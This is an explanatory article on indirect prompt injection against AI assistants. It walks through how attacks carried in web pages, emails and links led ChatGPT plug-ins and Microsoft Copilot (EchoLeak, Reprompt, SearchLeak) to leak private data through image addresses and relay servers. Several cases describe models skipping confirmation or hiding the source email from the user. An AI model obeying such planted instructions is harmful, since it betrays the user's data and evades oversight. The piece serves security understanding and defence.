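# How an attack from one website can reach other documents in an AI chat session

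## Why documents in one chat session are not kept apart

While answering a user, an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot may read text the user did not write, including web pages, emails, files from a company drive and the output of other software. A *chat session* is one conversation together with everything the assistant reads or retrieves during it. Some of this material is private, and some comes from strangers. Since 2023, security researchers have shown in several products that an assistant can follow instructions in a stranger's text as if the user had typed them, and that these instructions can make it send the private material to the stranger. Security engineers call this transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it *exfiltration*.

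The danger grew with the number of sources. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says that early AI systems were conversations between a single user and a single AI, while today's products include content from many places, including the open internet. Web browsers had a similar problem decades ago. People now keep their bank and an unknown blog open side by side, and the blog ordinarily cannot read the bank's page. AI assistants have no equally firm boundary between documents in a session because of how a language model receives its input.

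### How an assistant assembles its context

A language model takes in one stream of text, called the *context*, and produces a continuation of it. Ordinary software around the model assembles the context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for messages from OpenAI, "developer" for messages from whoever built the application, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's earlier output, and "tool" for the output of other programs.

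When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the model writes a message to the browsing tool, which fetches the page. The software then adds the page's text to the list of messages and runs the model again on the whole list. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends the turn. Emails, search results and files from a cloud drive can all enter the list in the same way. Vendors call the services that supply them plug-ins, connectors, apps or tools, and *integration* here means any of these. Moving on to another question does not remove anything from the context. When a conversation grows too long, ChatGPT drops part of it and prioritises the newest and most relevant material, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

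The role labels record only roughly where text came from. The application sets them, so a web page's author cannot simply change them, but "tool" shows only that a program delivered the text, not who wrote it. A confidential contract from the company drive and an anonymous forum post get the same role, as do the outputs of two apps that share a conversation. The "user" label is also imprecise, since OpenAI also describes it as a catch-all for data that an application wants to supply.

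Before the model processes the messages, the software converts them into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the role labels become markers in the same stream. Training teaches the model to treat text differently depending on the marker before it, but no separate program enforces the difference. OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool messages and quoted text "No Authority", which means that the model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated authority to them. The Model Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow it.

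*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well four openly available models learn role markers. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it associates with a piece of text. The training passages were identical apart from their role markers, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect. The researchers then took text that real users had written in 200 conversations and wrapped it in tool markers. The probes gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and "tool" at most 20 per cent. If the models had relied on the markers alone, the probes should have returned "tool" almost every time. The models identified the speaker mostly by how the text sounded, which an attacker can control.

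Those four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may do better. Other researchers are trying to build the missing separation into the model itself. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation and proposes a way to measure it, though only for models that answer a single prompt. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the numerical vectors representing data, so that data and instructions differ from the first step of processing.

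### What the browser's rule blocks

Browsers keep websites apart with a rule called the *same-origin policy*, which they enforce from outside the pages themselves. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), published as internet standard RFC 6454, sets out the policy's principles. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as "https"), a host name and a port number. Pages that share all three may interact freely, but a script from one origin generally may not read information from another unless the other site opts in. So a script on the unknown blog cannot read the bank balance in the next tab, even though the same browser displays both.

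The policy restricts reading far more than sending. A page may display images from any origin and send information to any origin, within limits on the form of the request. Barth explains that a browser that blocked all requests across origins would stop people from following links between sites, which the web depends on. This freedom to send is tolerable for an ordinary page because a hostile script that cannot read the bank's page has little of the bank's data to send.

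An assistant upsets that arrangement because it obtains the two documents through access that the user has given it, perhaps with a browsing tool for one and a drive integration for the other. No script from the hostile site needs to read anything. By the time the model runs, both texts are in one context, and the browser has no origins left to compare. Only the permissive half of the policy remains, the freedom to send requests and load images. Barth warns, while discussing a different way boundaries can shift, that combining two mutually distrusting parties in one origin might let one attack the other, and a shared context comes close to combining them in this way.

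Browsers also give active content, such as scripts, the authority of its site, but give passive content, such as pictures, none. They tell the two apart by the file's declared type. A language model has no equivalent distinction and may treat any sentence it reads as an instruction. Barth also notes that browser makers once tried to track sensitive data and prevent its exfiltration directly, but found this hard to implement at the time. Labelling data by source has since returned as a proposed defence for AI agents.

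### Instructions from a stranger, access from the user

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named the resulting attack *indirect prompt injection*. An attacker places instructions in material that an assistant is likely to read, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker has no direct access to the conversation. The instructions may be in a web page found by a search, an email, a passage the user copies from a website, or an image, if the model can process images.

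Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on GPT-4, with search, email, an address book and a memory that all returned prepared content. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Text on the page that was hidden from human visitors could steer it. Bing Chat at the time ended the session when a user typed an instruction meant to break its rules, but it did not filter similar instructions in a page. In most of the demonstrations, the model kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the conversation, so it could answer a question about tomorrow's weather and then ask about the user's name and work. The experiments used local pages and mock services, so they did not expose bystanders' data. The researchers judged that effective defences were then lacking.

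OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks seen in practice increasingly resemble social engineering (talking people into things) rather than a bare command to disregard the user.

SQL injection is an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent it by passing the typed text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no separate place for data and only predicts the next token from the text so far. He thinks that comparing the two attacks creates false confidence. He prefers an older idea, the *confused deputy*, which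 is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do what they have no authority to do themselves. A stranger who writes a web page cannot open the user's contract, but the page can contain instructions that get the assistant to use the access the user gave it.

Browsers can be confused deputies too. A hostile page can sometimes make a visitor's browser send a damaging request to another site where the visitor is logged in, a flaw Barth traces to the freedom to send. Developers can fix a conventional confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. David C, however, calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers can make attacks less likely and less damaging but cannot expect to eliminate them. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said the same month that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

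David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of a party whenever it processes that party's text. Under this strict rule, an assistant that had read a stranger's page could no longer read the user's files or send the user's email, which would remove much of the benefit of having everything in one session.

### Five conditions for a leak

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, attributes the danger to a combination of three capabilities in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. Each has legitimate uses, and an assistant with none of them would do little for most people. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, similarly observes that harm from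 agents in general arises from a combination of authorised actions, none of which need be harmful alone. An email integration can meet two of Willison's conditions, since a mailbox contains private messages and anyone can send email to it.

Willison lists seventeen reports of such leaks in working products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. That choice is understandable, because removing access to private data or outside content would have defeated the product's purpose.

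The three conditions make an attack possible. It succeeds in a given session only if the model also follows the injected instruction and no effective check stops it.

How often an agent obeys a command hidden in a web page varies widely with the model and with the text around the command. In one experiment Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a private file and asked it to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to send the file away. Most of the models sent it in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts, but one small model did so in 26 per cent. In a second experiment they kept the command fixed and varied only the text around it, over 1,000 attempts. The agent sent the file 2 per cent of the time when the command scored least like user text on their probe, and 70 per cent of the time when it scored most like user text. An attack that rarely succeeds on average can therefore still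 succeed often with particular wording.

Training a model to rank messages by their source helps it resist attacks. OpenAI trains its models to put system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes an experimental version of GPT-5 Mini given extra practice on simple conflicts between these ranks. Its score on conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and it resisted malicious tool output better than the original on two benchmarks. At least one of those benchmarks used a fixed set of attacks, whereas real attackers revise theirs. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers came close to complete success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. For the same reason, Willison is scornful of filters advertised as catching 95 per cent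 of attacks.

A check, by contrast, works outside the model's judgement about whose instructions to follow. The application might ask the user before it sends an email, or refuse to load images from servers that are not on an *allowlist*, a list of the only destinations it may contact. A check blocks particular uses of a product's ability to send data out, whereas a product with no external communication lacks that ability. The word "effective" is included because attackers can satisfy the checks in many products.

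### Where the data lies and how it leaves

Attacks that meet all five conditions still differ in what they can reach. In some, the private data is already in the session because the user pasted it, uploaded it or asked about it earlier, and the injected instructions only have to make the model repeat it. In others, the instructions first make the assistant fetch the data through an integration. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a compilation of flaws in real products, describes a case of fetching in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email made the assistant search the user's inbox for sensitive information and hide what it found in a link. Clicking the link sent the data out. Researchers disclosed the flaw to Microsoft in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Rehberger mentions no real victims. Fetching puts the contents of the connected accounts at risk, as well as the data already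 in the session.

The way data leaves the session also varies. An *outbound channel* is any action by the assistant, or by the software around it, that an attacker can observe. Sometimes it is the intended function of an integration, such as an email tool sending a message to the attacker's address. Sometimes it is a side effect. Rehberger describes applications that load an image from an outside server, with private text in the image's address, and messaging programs that automatically visit a link to show a preview. Fetching a web page can also be an outbound channel. These actions all look like reading, but each sends a request to a server whose owner can record it.

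Such a side effect is a *side channel*. In the broad sense that suits chat assistants, the term means any outbound channel not meant for sending data, including timing, image requests and even the choice of which link to open. Greshake and colleagues already used it broadly, for search queries that carry a user's details to an attacker. In cryptography and hardware security, it usually means only a leak through a physical or measurable trace of a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws.

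The remedy depends on the route the attack uses. A confirmation box before every outgoing email is annoying but workable, but few people would tolerate one before every picture.

### An invented example

Suppose Marta buys steel for a manufacturer. She uploads a confidential draft contract, which sets 640 euros a tonne as the most her company will pay, and asks an AI assistant which clauses need work. Later in the same session, she asks it to summarize an online article about the steel market. A steel seller wrote the article and hid an instruction in the page.

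1. The assistant fetches the article. Its text enters the context beside the contract, along with the hidden instruction, which directs the assistant to find any price limit in the conversation and to show a picture from the author's server with that figure in the picture's address.
2. The model processes the whole context and treats the instruction as Marta's. It takes the figure 640 from the contract and puts it into the address. It opens no file at this point, because the contract is already there.
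3. The summary appears on Marta's screen with a reference to the picture. Her application requests the picture from the author's server, and the address of that web request includes 640. The server's log records it.

Marta gets a usable summary and perhaps a blank square. The same-origin policy is not broken, because no script from the article read the contract and a page may load images from anywhere. The attack leaks data already in the session through a side channel.

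Opening a new session for the article protects Marta only if the assistant cannot reach the contract from there. In that case, the model finds no price limit in the second step, and any request for the picture contains none of her private data. But if the new session is connected to the drive where she keeps the contract, a slightly different instruction could make the assistant fetch it.

The untrusted content is hard to remove. There would have been no attack if the assistant had never read the article, but Marta had no reason to suspect the article, and she might not have been safe without it. If a supplier drafted the contract, the supplier could have hidden an instruction in it, making the private document the hostile one too.

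Without external communication, the leak stops after the second step. The model may still follow the author's instruction, and 640 may appear out of place in the summary, but the figure goes no further than Marta's screen. This is true only if every outbound channel is closed. If the application doesn't load pictures but still displays links, the author can have the model put the figure in a link and hope that Marta clicks it.

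If the model does not comply, the second step fails and Marta gets a plain summary. This protects Marta in this session, but it is weaker evidence that other buyers are safe, and the article's author loses nothing when an attempt fails. Suppose 100 people, each with a contract in their session, have their assistants read the article, and the model complies 2 per cent of the time. If the sessions are independent, the chance that at least one price limit leaks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

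A check can still stop the request in the third step, even if the earlier steps have succeeded. An application with an allowlist compares the picture's address with the list, does not find the author's server, and sends nothing. If the application asks Marta for permission instead, the protection depends on what it shows her and how she interprets it. If it shows only the server's name, she cannot see that the request contains a figure. If it shows the whole address, she has to recognise 640 among the other characters, and the author could have had the model write the number in a code that looks like any other picture's file name. David C therefore puts more weight on safeguards that follow fixed rules and limit what the system can do, whatever text has reached the model.

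## ChatGPT plug-ins in 2023: a web page that reached the user's email

In the spring of 2023 OpenAI released web browsing and *plug-ins*, which connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. These features brought a great deal of outside text into ChatGPT sessions. Losey (2023), in *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4*, dates the start of the public release to 12 May. On 19 May the security researcher Johann Rehberger posted a screenshot of ChatGPT opening a web page, following instructions in its text to read the user's email, and sending a summary to an outside server. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaving through ChatGPT plug-ins. OpenAI closed the plug-in platform in 2024, and the "plugins" in its October 2026 release notes belong to a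 newer product.

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes how the platform worked. Each plug-in came with a plain-English description of what it did and which requests it accepted. When a user enabled the plug-in, ChatGPT's software placed this description in the context. The model decided whether to call the plug-in and what data to send it. The plug-in ran on its developer's own server, and its reply went back into the context. According to a guide by MIT Sloan, a user could enable up to three plug-ins in one session. They shared the conversation, so a reply from one could affect the model's requests to another.

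### Who held which authority

Rehberger used two plug-ins, WebPilot and Zapier. WebPilot fetched web pages, and Zapier connected ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. Zapier relied on OAuth, a standard for delegated login. After the user approves access once, the plug-in can act in the user's name without a password. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the steps of the attack.

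1. Rehberger placed instructions in a web page. He had authority over that text and nothing else. Anyone who controls part of a page could do the same.
2. The user had ChatGPT open the page. WebPilot fetched it, which took no special authority because the page was public.
3. The page's text entered the context, and the model followed it. The model could call every plug-in the user had enabled.
4. The model asked Zapier for the latest email. Zapier held the user's permission to read the mailbox. The request came from ChatGPT in the usual way, and Zapier returned the email.
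5. The model condensed the email to 20 words and added them, in encoded form, to an address on a server that Rehberger controlled. This took no authority beyond the ability to write text.
6. The model had WebPilot open that address. To WebPilot this was one more public page, and the server received the summary as part of the request.

Unlike Marta's contract, the email was not in the session when the attack began. Neither the page's author nor WebPilot had access to the mailbox, so the attack depended on the model being able to pass material between the two plug-ins. Rehberger chose the length of twenty words, which can be enough to do damage. Thacker (2023) points out that someone who can read a person's email can often take over most of that person's other accounts. Rehberger reported no victims and gave no success rate, so his test shows that the attack was possible but not how often it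 would have worked.

ChatGPT sometimes stopped to ask the user's permission, so Rehberger included an instruction to continue without asking. Asking permission is a weak safeguard when the model decides whether to do it, because the text that misleads the model can also stop it from asking.

### Forged requests that can also read

Rehberger had first seen one plug-in's reply trigger another plug-in when a web page made ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plug-in. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, a post from the same month, he proposed the name *cross plug-in request forgery*. The name comes from cross-site request forgery, an older attack that turns a browser into a confused deputy. A hostile page might use that older attack to change something on another system, such as the firewall settings on the visitor's home router, but the same-origin policy normally stops the page from reading the reply.

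With plug-ins, the attacker could do both. Rehberger stressed in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* that ChatGPT had several ways to send a plug-in's output to an attacker's server. An attacker could therefore use a plain lookup, which web developers could usually regard as safe from request forgery, to steal the data it returned.

He found a more drastic case in Chat with Code, a plug-in for GitHub, where programmers keep their code in repositories. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes a web page that made ChatGPT switch all of a user's private repositories to public. The attacker needed no server to receive the code, because anyone could now read it on GitHub. An allowlist of image or link addresses would not have stopped this, because after reading the page ChatGPT contacted only the service the user had connected.

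Rehberger counted 51 plug-ins that used delegated login among the 445 in OpenAI's store. He thought these might have the same weakness, reasoning that they probably acted for the user or saw private data. He tested only a few of the 51 and found more that an attacker could use to reach personal data or run code on other machines. The total number with the flaw remains unknown.

### Conversations that left inside a picture's address

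A month before the email demonstration, Rehberger had reported a simpler leak to OpenAI that needed no connected account. In his test, a page opened through a plug-in made the model put a summary of the conversation so far in the address of an image. As in Marta's case, the chat window leaked the data by loading the image automatically. The text that reached Rehberger's server included a password-like phrase the user had typed earlier in the session.

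Roman Samoilenko had found the same flaw in late March, before most users had plug-ins. In his version, described in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023), a website added instructions to any text that a visitor copied from it, and the visitor then had to paste the text into ChatGPT. Plug-ins made this step unnecessary, because the model could fetch the hostile text itself. Rehberger made that point to OpenAI, which told him that loading images was a feature and that it planned no change.

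OpenAI began to restrict the channel in December 2023. By then Rehberger had built a customised ChatGPT called "The Thief", which, SecurityWeek reported, tried to get users to reveal their email address and password and sent these to an outside server. He could still demonstrate it on a consenting victim the day before the restriction appeared. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the new check, in which the chat window asked an OpenAI server whether a picture's address was safe before showing the picture. Rehberger tried one address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits. Nine of the 36 passed, and he sent the word "hi" one letter at a time. Sending data this way is slow and gives both the user and OpenAI a better chance of noticing.

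The larger gap was that each version of ChatGPT had to run the check itself. The iPhone app did not run it, and neither did the Mac app when OpenAI released it in 2024, as Rehberger later found.

### The plug-in store as a whole

Rehberger looked for plug-ins he could exploit, while Iqbal and colleagues examined the store systematically. They took the 268 plug-ins listed on 6 June 2023, read each one's description and technical specification, and tried out those that looked risky. They mounted no attacks, so they counted plug-ins with a risky capability. They found 35 that could gather more user data than they should, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account with another service, and six that could take control of the ChatGPT session. They caution that such cases may result from bugs or careless design as well as malice.

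One of the six, AMZPRO, helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon. The plug-in's own description included an instruction to always reply in English. Once a user had enabled it, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English, even though nobody had called the plug-in. The effect was trivial, but a harmful instruction could have entered the session the same way, without a hostile web page, because enabling a plug-in added its developer's text to the context.

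Other plug-ins received private text because they needed it to function. When the researchers tested PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into documents, the material sent to its server included login credentials. According to its privacy policy, the plug-in collected no personal information, but the researchers found nothing in its specification that would filter such information out. Users also could not always control which company received their data. When the researchers enabled two shopping plug-ins, Tira and Jio, and asked to shop from Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio.

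Iqbal and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the shared conversation. They proposed running each plug-in in its own sandbox (a closed-off compartment), with a defined procedure for passing information between sandboxes. In Rehberger's demonstration, a sandbox that could fetch pages but not call Zapier would have stopped the attack at the fourth step. But much would depend on the procedure, because if the sandbox returned its summary as free text, the summary could include the page's instructions. OpenAI's later app platform again put several apps in one conversation.

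When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI thanked them and said the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users and plug-ins at risk too. At least one plug-in company told them that it had already reported its problem to OpenAI, the only company that could fix it, and that OpenAI had not done so.

### Asking the user first

Zapier responded quickly to the email demonstration by requiring the logged-in user to confirm each action. Embrace The Red explains that if the confirmation were just a link in the chat, the hostile page could make ChatGPT open it. Zapier's *Use AI actions within an AI app* describes a later version of the procedure, in which the user reviews the action, confirms it and returns to the AI app.

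OpenAI also adopted a rule that its store would reject plug-ins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Chat with Code was in the store anyway. Rehberger says he contacted OpenAI about such flaws at least four times and got little response. Then a user complained on Reddit that ChatGPT had posted an entry to a GitHub project unasked, apparently by accident, while Chat with Code and a link-reading plug-in were enabled. The incident reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Within hours, OpenAI removed Chat with Code because it lacked a confirmation step, but left other plug-ins with the same flaw in the store.

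Better enforcement would still have left a gap. Iqbal and colleagues describe the requirement as covering requests that might alter the user's data, which would include changing the GitHub repositories but not reading an email.

OpenAI ended the plug-in programme in 2024, stopping new plug-in conversations on 19 March and existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its developer forum. In the announcement quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI attributed the decision to the popularity of GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build) and did not mention security.

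GPTs reach outside services through "actions", and the builder of an action can flag it as consequential. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* requires ChatGPT to ask the user before every consequential action. For any other action, ChatGPT offers an "always allow" button. If the builder sets no flag, ChatGPT treats requests that retrieve data as inconsequential and all others as consequential.

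These defaults keep the old distinction between reading data and changing it. Suppose a user clicks "always allow" on a mailbox lookup to get her messages summarised. A hostile page that her assistant opens a week later can use the same permission without her being asked again.

The builder also has more control than the user over confirmation prompts. In the forum thread *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, one builder reports turning off the prompt by flagging a request that sends data as inconsequential. The motive can be harmless. Another builder, in *Custom GPTs*, found it tiresome that ChatGPT asked every time. According to Zapier's *Create AI actions within an AI app*, Zapier also made its own preview optional and left it off by default inside GPTs, although ChatGPT's own prompt could still appear.

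Rehberger recommends showing the user the action and the data involved before anything happens, so that she can judge the request. In his account of the email attack, he also wanted users to see which plug-in would receive the data and perhaps be able to edit that data. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which uses the same flag, comes close to this for requests that change something, because it shows the user the data and lets her allow or decline the request. But once she has connected a service, Copilot by default retrieves data from it without further confirmation. Microsoft also lets developers customise the wording of the prompt, so the user may be relying on a description written by the developer whose request she is judging.

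Even an accurate and complete confirmation prompt might not have saved the victim in Rehberger's demonstration. Before the fourth step, the user would have seen a request for ChatGPT to read the latest email through Zapier, which looks routine to someone who connected Zapier for that purpose. Before the sixth step, the user would have faced Marta's problem of a web address with the data encoded in it. To have good reason to refuse, the user would have needed the prompt to decode the data and name the destination's owner.

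Most of all, she would need to know that the request came from the page, not from her. The software cannot reliably show this, because the model does not record which sentence in the context led to a request. It could show a less specific warning that ChatGPT had read a stranger's page since her last message and was now trying to open her mailbox. Neither warning helps if the approval prompt never appears, as happened in 2026 when an approval setting in a workplace assistant failed.

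## Microsoft Copilot: EchoLeak and the leaks that followed

A confirmation prompt guards only the actions that a developer has put behind it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security startup, found a way to take private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action that required confirmation. They called the flaw EchoLeak. The data left when Copilot answered an employee's question and a picture loaded on the employee's screen.

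Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace edition of Microsoft's assistant, works inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. It can read any email or file that the employee using it can read. EchoLeak was a flaw that let an outsider obtain some of that material by sending the employee one email. Its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

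*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives a good step-by-step explanation of the attack. It relies entirely on published material, much of it Aim's own, and does not reproduce the attack, so it is not independent confirmation. Microsoft confirmed the flaw by fixing it and publishing an advisory.

### How the email reached the files

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches her mail and files for relevant passages and adds those, rather than her whole mailbox, to its context. This technique is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The search also covers mail from outside the company. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the attacker cannot use the company's Copilot or access its systems.

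1. The outsider sends the employee an email containing hidden instructions. It is plain text with no malicious attachment, so the company's mail filters let it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, perhaps about a project. The software retrieves the outsider's email along with internal documents and puts them all in one context.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive details in the context and writes them into the address of a picture in its answer.
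4. The employee's chat window loads the picture automatically. The request carries the details to the outsider's server.

Aim called the attack *zero-click* because the employee doesn't have to click anything the attacker made, or even open the email. She does have to ask Copilot a question that brings the email into its context, but people with Copilot ask it questions often, and the attacker can wait. Rehberger's 2024 attack on Copilot also began with an email, but the data left only if the user clicked a link.

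In the sequence above, Copilot leaks whatever it retrieved to answer the employee's question. The attacker cannot choose that question, so the exposure depends on what the employee happens to ask. A question about a planned merger, for example, may expose the plan. Reddy and Gujral also describe the email itself as making Copilot access internal files, which would put more at risk, but they do not show that step separately. Aim called the underlying failure an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from outside the company led the model to use data from inside it.

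The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. The employee would have seen a reply with no sign of an outside source, and perhaps a picture that failed to load.

### Three safeguards

Microsoft had anticipated attacks like this. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limited where images could load from. The attack had to get past all three in that order.

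The classifier screened for what Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attempts. An email that openly told Copilot to disregard its instructions would have triggered it. Aim's researchers phrased their email as a request to the person receiving it, and the classifier did not block it. This weakness is hard to fix because business email consists largely of requests. A request to collect the project files is harmless if a colleague reads it but dangerous if Copilot acts on it, and the wording may be the same in both cases.

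The link filter checked Copilot's answers. Copilot writes them in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures, and the filter removed outside links written in the usual form. It missed links written in another form, which puts the address in a different place from the link text, and the chat window displayed these as working links. If the employee clicked one, data could leak. The researchers then used the same form for a picture, which the chat window would request without a click, as ChatGPT's had in 2023.

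The browser rule was a *content security policy*, a web application's list of the servers from which its pages may load pictures, scripts and other material. The browser enforces the list, so nothing the model writes can change it. Copilot's list did not include the attacker's server, so the browser refused to load the picture from there. The researchers got around the policy by finding a server on the list that would pass the request on.

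### Relaying through a permitted service

Copilot's policy allowed Microsoft's own servers. One belonged to Teams, Microsoft's workplace messaging program, and generated previews of outside content by fetching whatever address a request named. The researchers had the model write a picture address that pointed to this preview service and included the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

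The browser found the preview service on its list and approved the request. The preview service then fetched the attacker's address, and the data arrived in the attacker's log. A content security policy controls only the requests that the browser makes, not what a permitted server does next.

Suppose Marta's application allows pictures from ten servers, none of them the steel seller's. If one of those servers will fetch any public address on request, the list in effect allows the whole public web, because the seller only has to put that server's name at the front of the picture's address. Limits on which pages an assistant may open have the same weakness.

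Security engineers call this trick *server-side request forgery*. The preview service is a conventional confused deputy, so the trick and its remedies were familiar long before language models. The service's developers can restrict who may use it and what it may fetch. Reddy and Gujral suggest a proxy that fetches only addresses with a valid signature, and only for a limited time. This would help as long as the application did not sign every address in the model's answer.

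Finding the relays is harder than repairing them. A large company runs many services that fetch things from the web, including previews, search, translation and virus scanning, and the people who write the list for Copilot may not know what each of them can do. The relay was Teams in EchoLeak and Bing in SearchLeak a year later.

### The fix and its cost

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. In Aim's account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) says the team disclosed several attack chains. Microsoft made some repairs in April and completed the fix on its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, says the whole process took nearly five months. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June.

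According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing pictures and the overlooked form of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly gave companies options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations. Excluding these messages addresses an earlier stage of the attack than the picture, but Copilot will then ignore some messages the employee needs.

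Reddy and Gujral go further and propose that Copilot draw each answer from one level of trust, using internal sources by default and outside ones only when the employee asks for them. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because the outsider's email would never have shared a context with the project files. But a buyer like Marta often wants Copilot to use both kinds of source together. To tell her whether a supplier's offer is below her company's limit, Copilot has to read an outside email and an internal document. It would have to refuse her request or make an exception to the rule, which a hostile supplier could exploit.

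Their study also includes a table of which defences should stop which steps of the attack. They expect labels on outside text to make the model less likely to obey it but not to prevent the leak by themselves, and they rate human approval of outside content more highly. These are judgements, since they ran no experiments, and at least one seems optimistic. They credit a strict content security policy with blocking the relay, but Copilot's policy was already an allowlist that included the relay.

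EchoLeak's advance was in how little it needed from the victim and how many safeguards it got past. Several accounts also call it a first. Goldman (2025) reported it in Fortune as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known use of prompt injection to cause actual data theft in a working product, and say that earlier attacks were largely theoretical. Their claim goes too far, because Rehberger had extracted a test user's email through ChatGPT two years earlier, and EchoLeak was also a researchers' demonstration. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

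### Three leaks that begin with a clicked link

The security company Varonis found the next three chains, Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Each begins when the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The attacker puts a prompt in the link, much as a link to a search engine can contain a query, and Copilot carries out the prompt with the victim's access.

EchoLeak worked because the model treated a stranger's email as if the employee had written it. A prompt in a link arrives where the user's own words normally do, so even a model that ignored all instructions in documents would presumably follow it. This attack has more in common with cross-site request forgery than with EchoLeak, and one long-standing remedy is for the site to put the text in the input box and wait for the user to press "send".

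**Reprompt** affected Copilot Personal, the consumer edition, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot's safeguard against sending data out applied only to the first request. The prompt in the link therefore told Copilot to perform each action twice. Copilot contacted the attacker's server, and the server's reply contained the next instruction, so after the click the attack continued as an indirect prompt injection.

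The instructions came one at a time, so the attacker could adapt them to earlier answers. If an answer revealed the victim's industry, the next instruction could request more about it. Varonis's examples include asking which files the victim had opened that day, where she lived and what holidays she had planned. The exchange could continue after she closed the chat. A company that inspected the original link would have seen that something was wrong with it, but not what data had been taken.

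Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026, according to Harper's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*. Varonis's account, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, calls Reprompt fundamentally different from EchoLeak because the victim types no prompt and needs no plug-in or connector. That is true, but Reprompt required the victim to click the attacker's link, while EchoLeak only required her to use Copilot as usual.

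**SearchLeak** extended the clicked-link attack to the workplace edition of Copilot, through its enterprise search. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details and login codes for other services among the data an attacker could take. The attacker could also reach files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. Even a small leak can be serious, because a six-digit login code fits easily into an image's address and may be all the attacker still needs to get into an account.

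Copilot had a safeguard against pictures here too. It displayed the answer as plain text, which keeps a browser from loading pictures. But Copilot sends its answer to the screen piece by piece, and as SoylentNews explains, the safeguard acted only when the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested the picture. Programmers call this a *race condition* because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

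The content security policy still blocked direct requests to the attacker's address. But it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing could fetch that address just as the Teams preview service had. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in June 2026, shortly before Varonis published it on 15 June.

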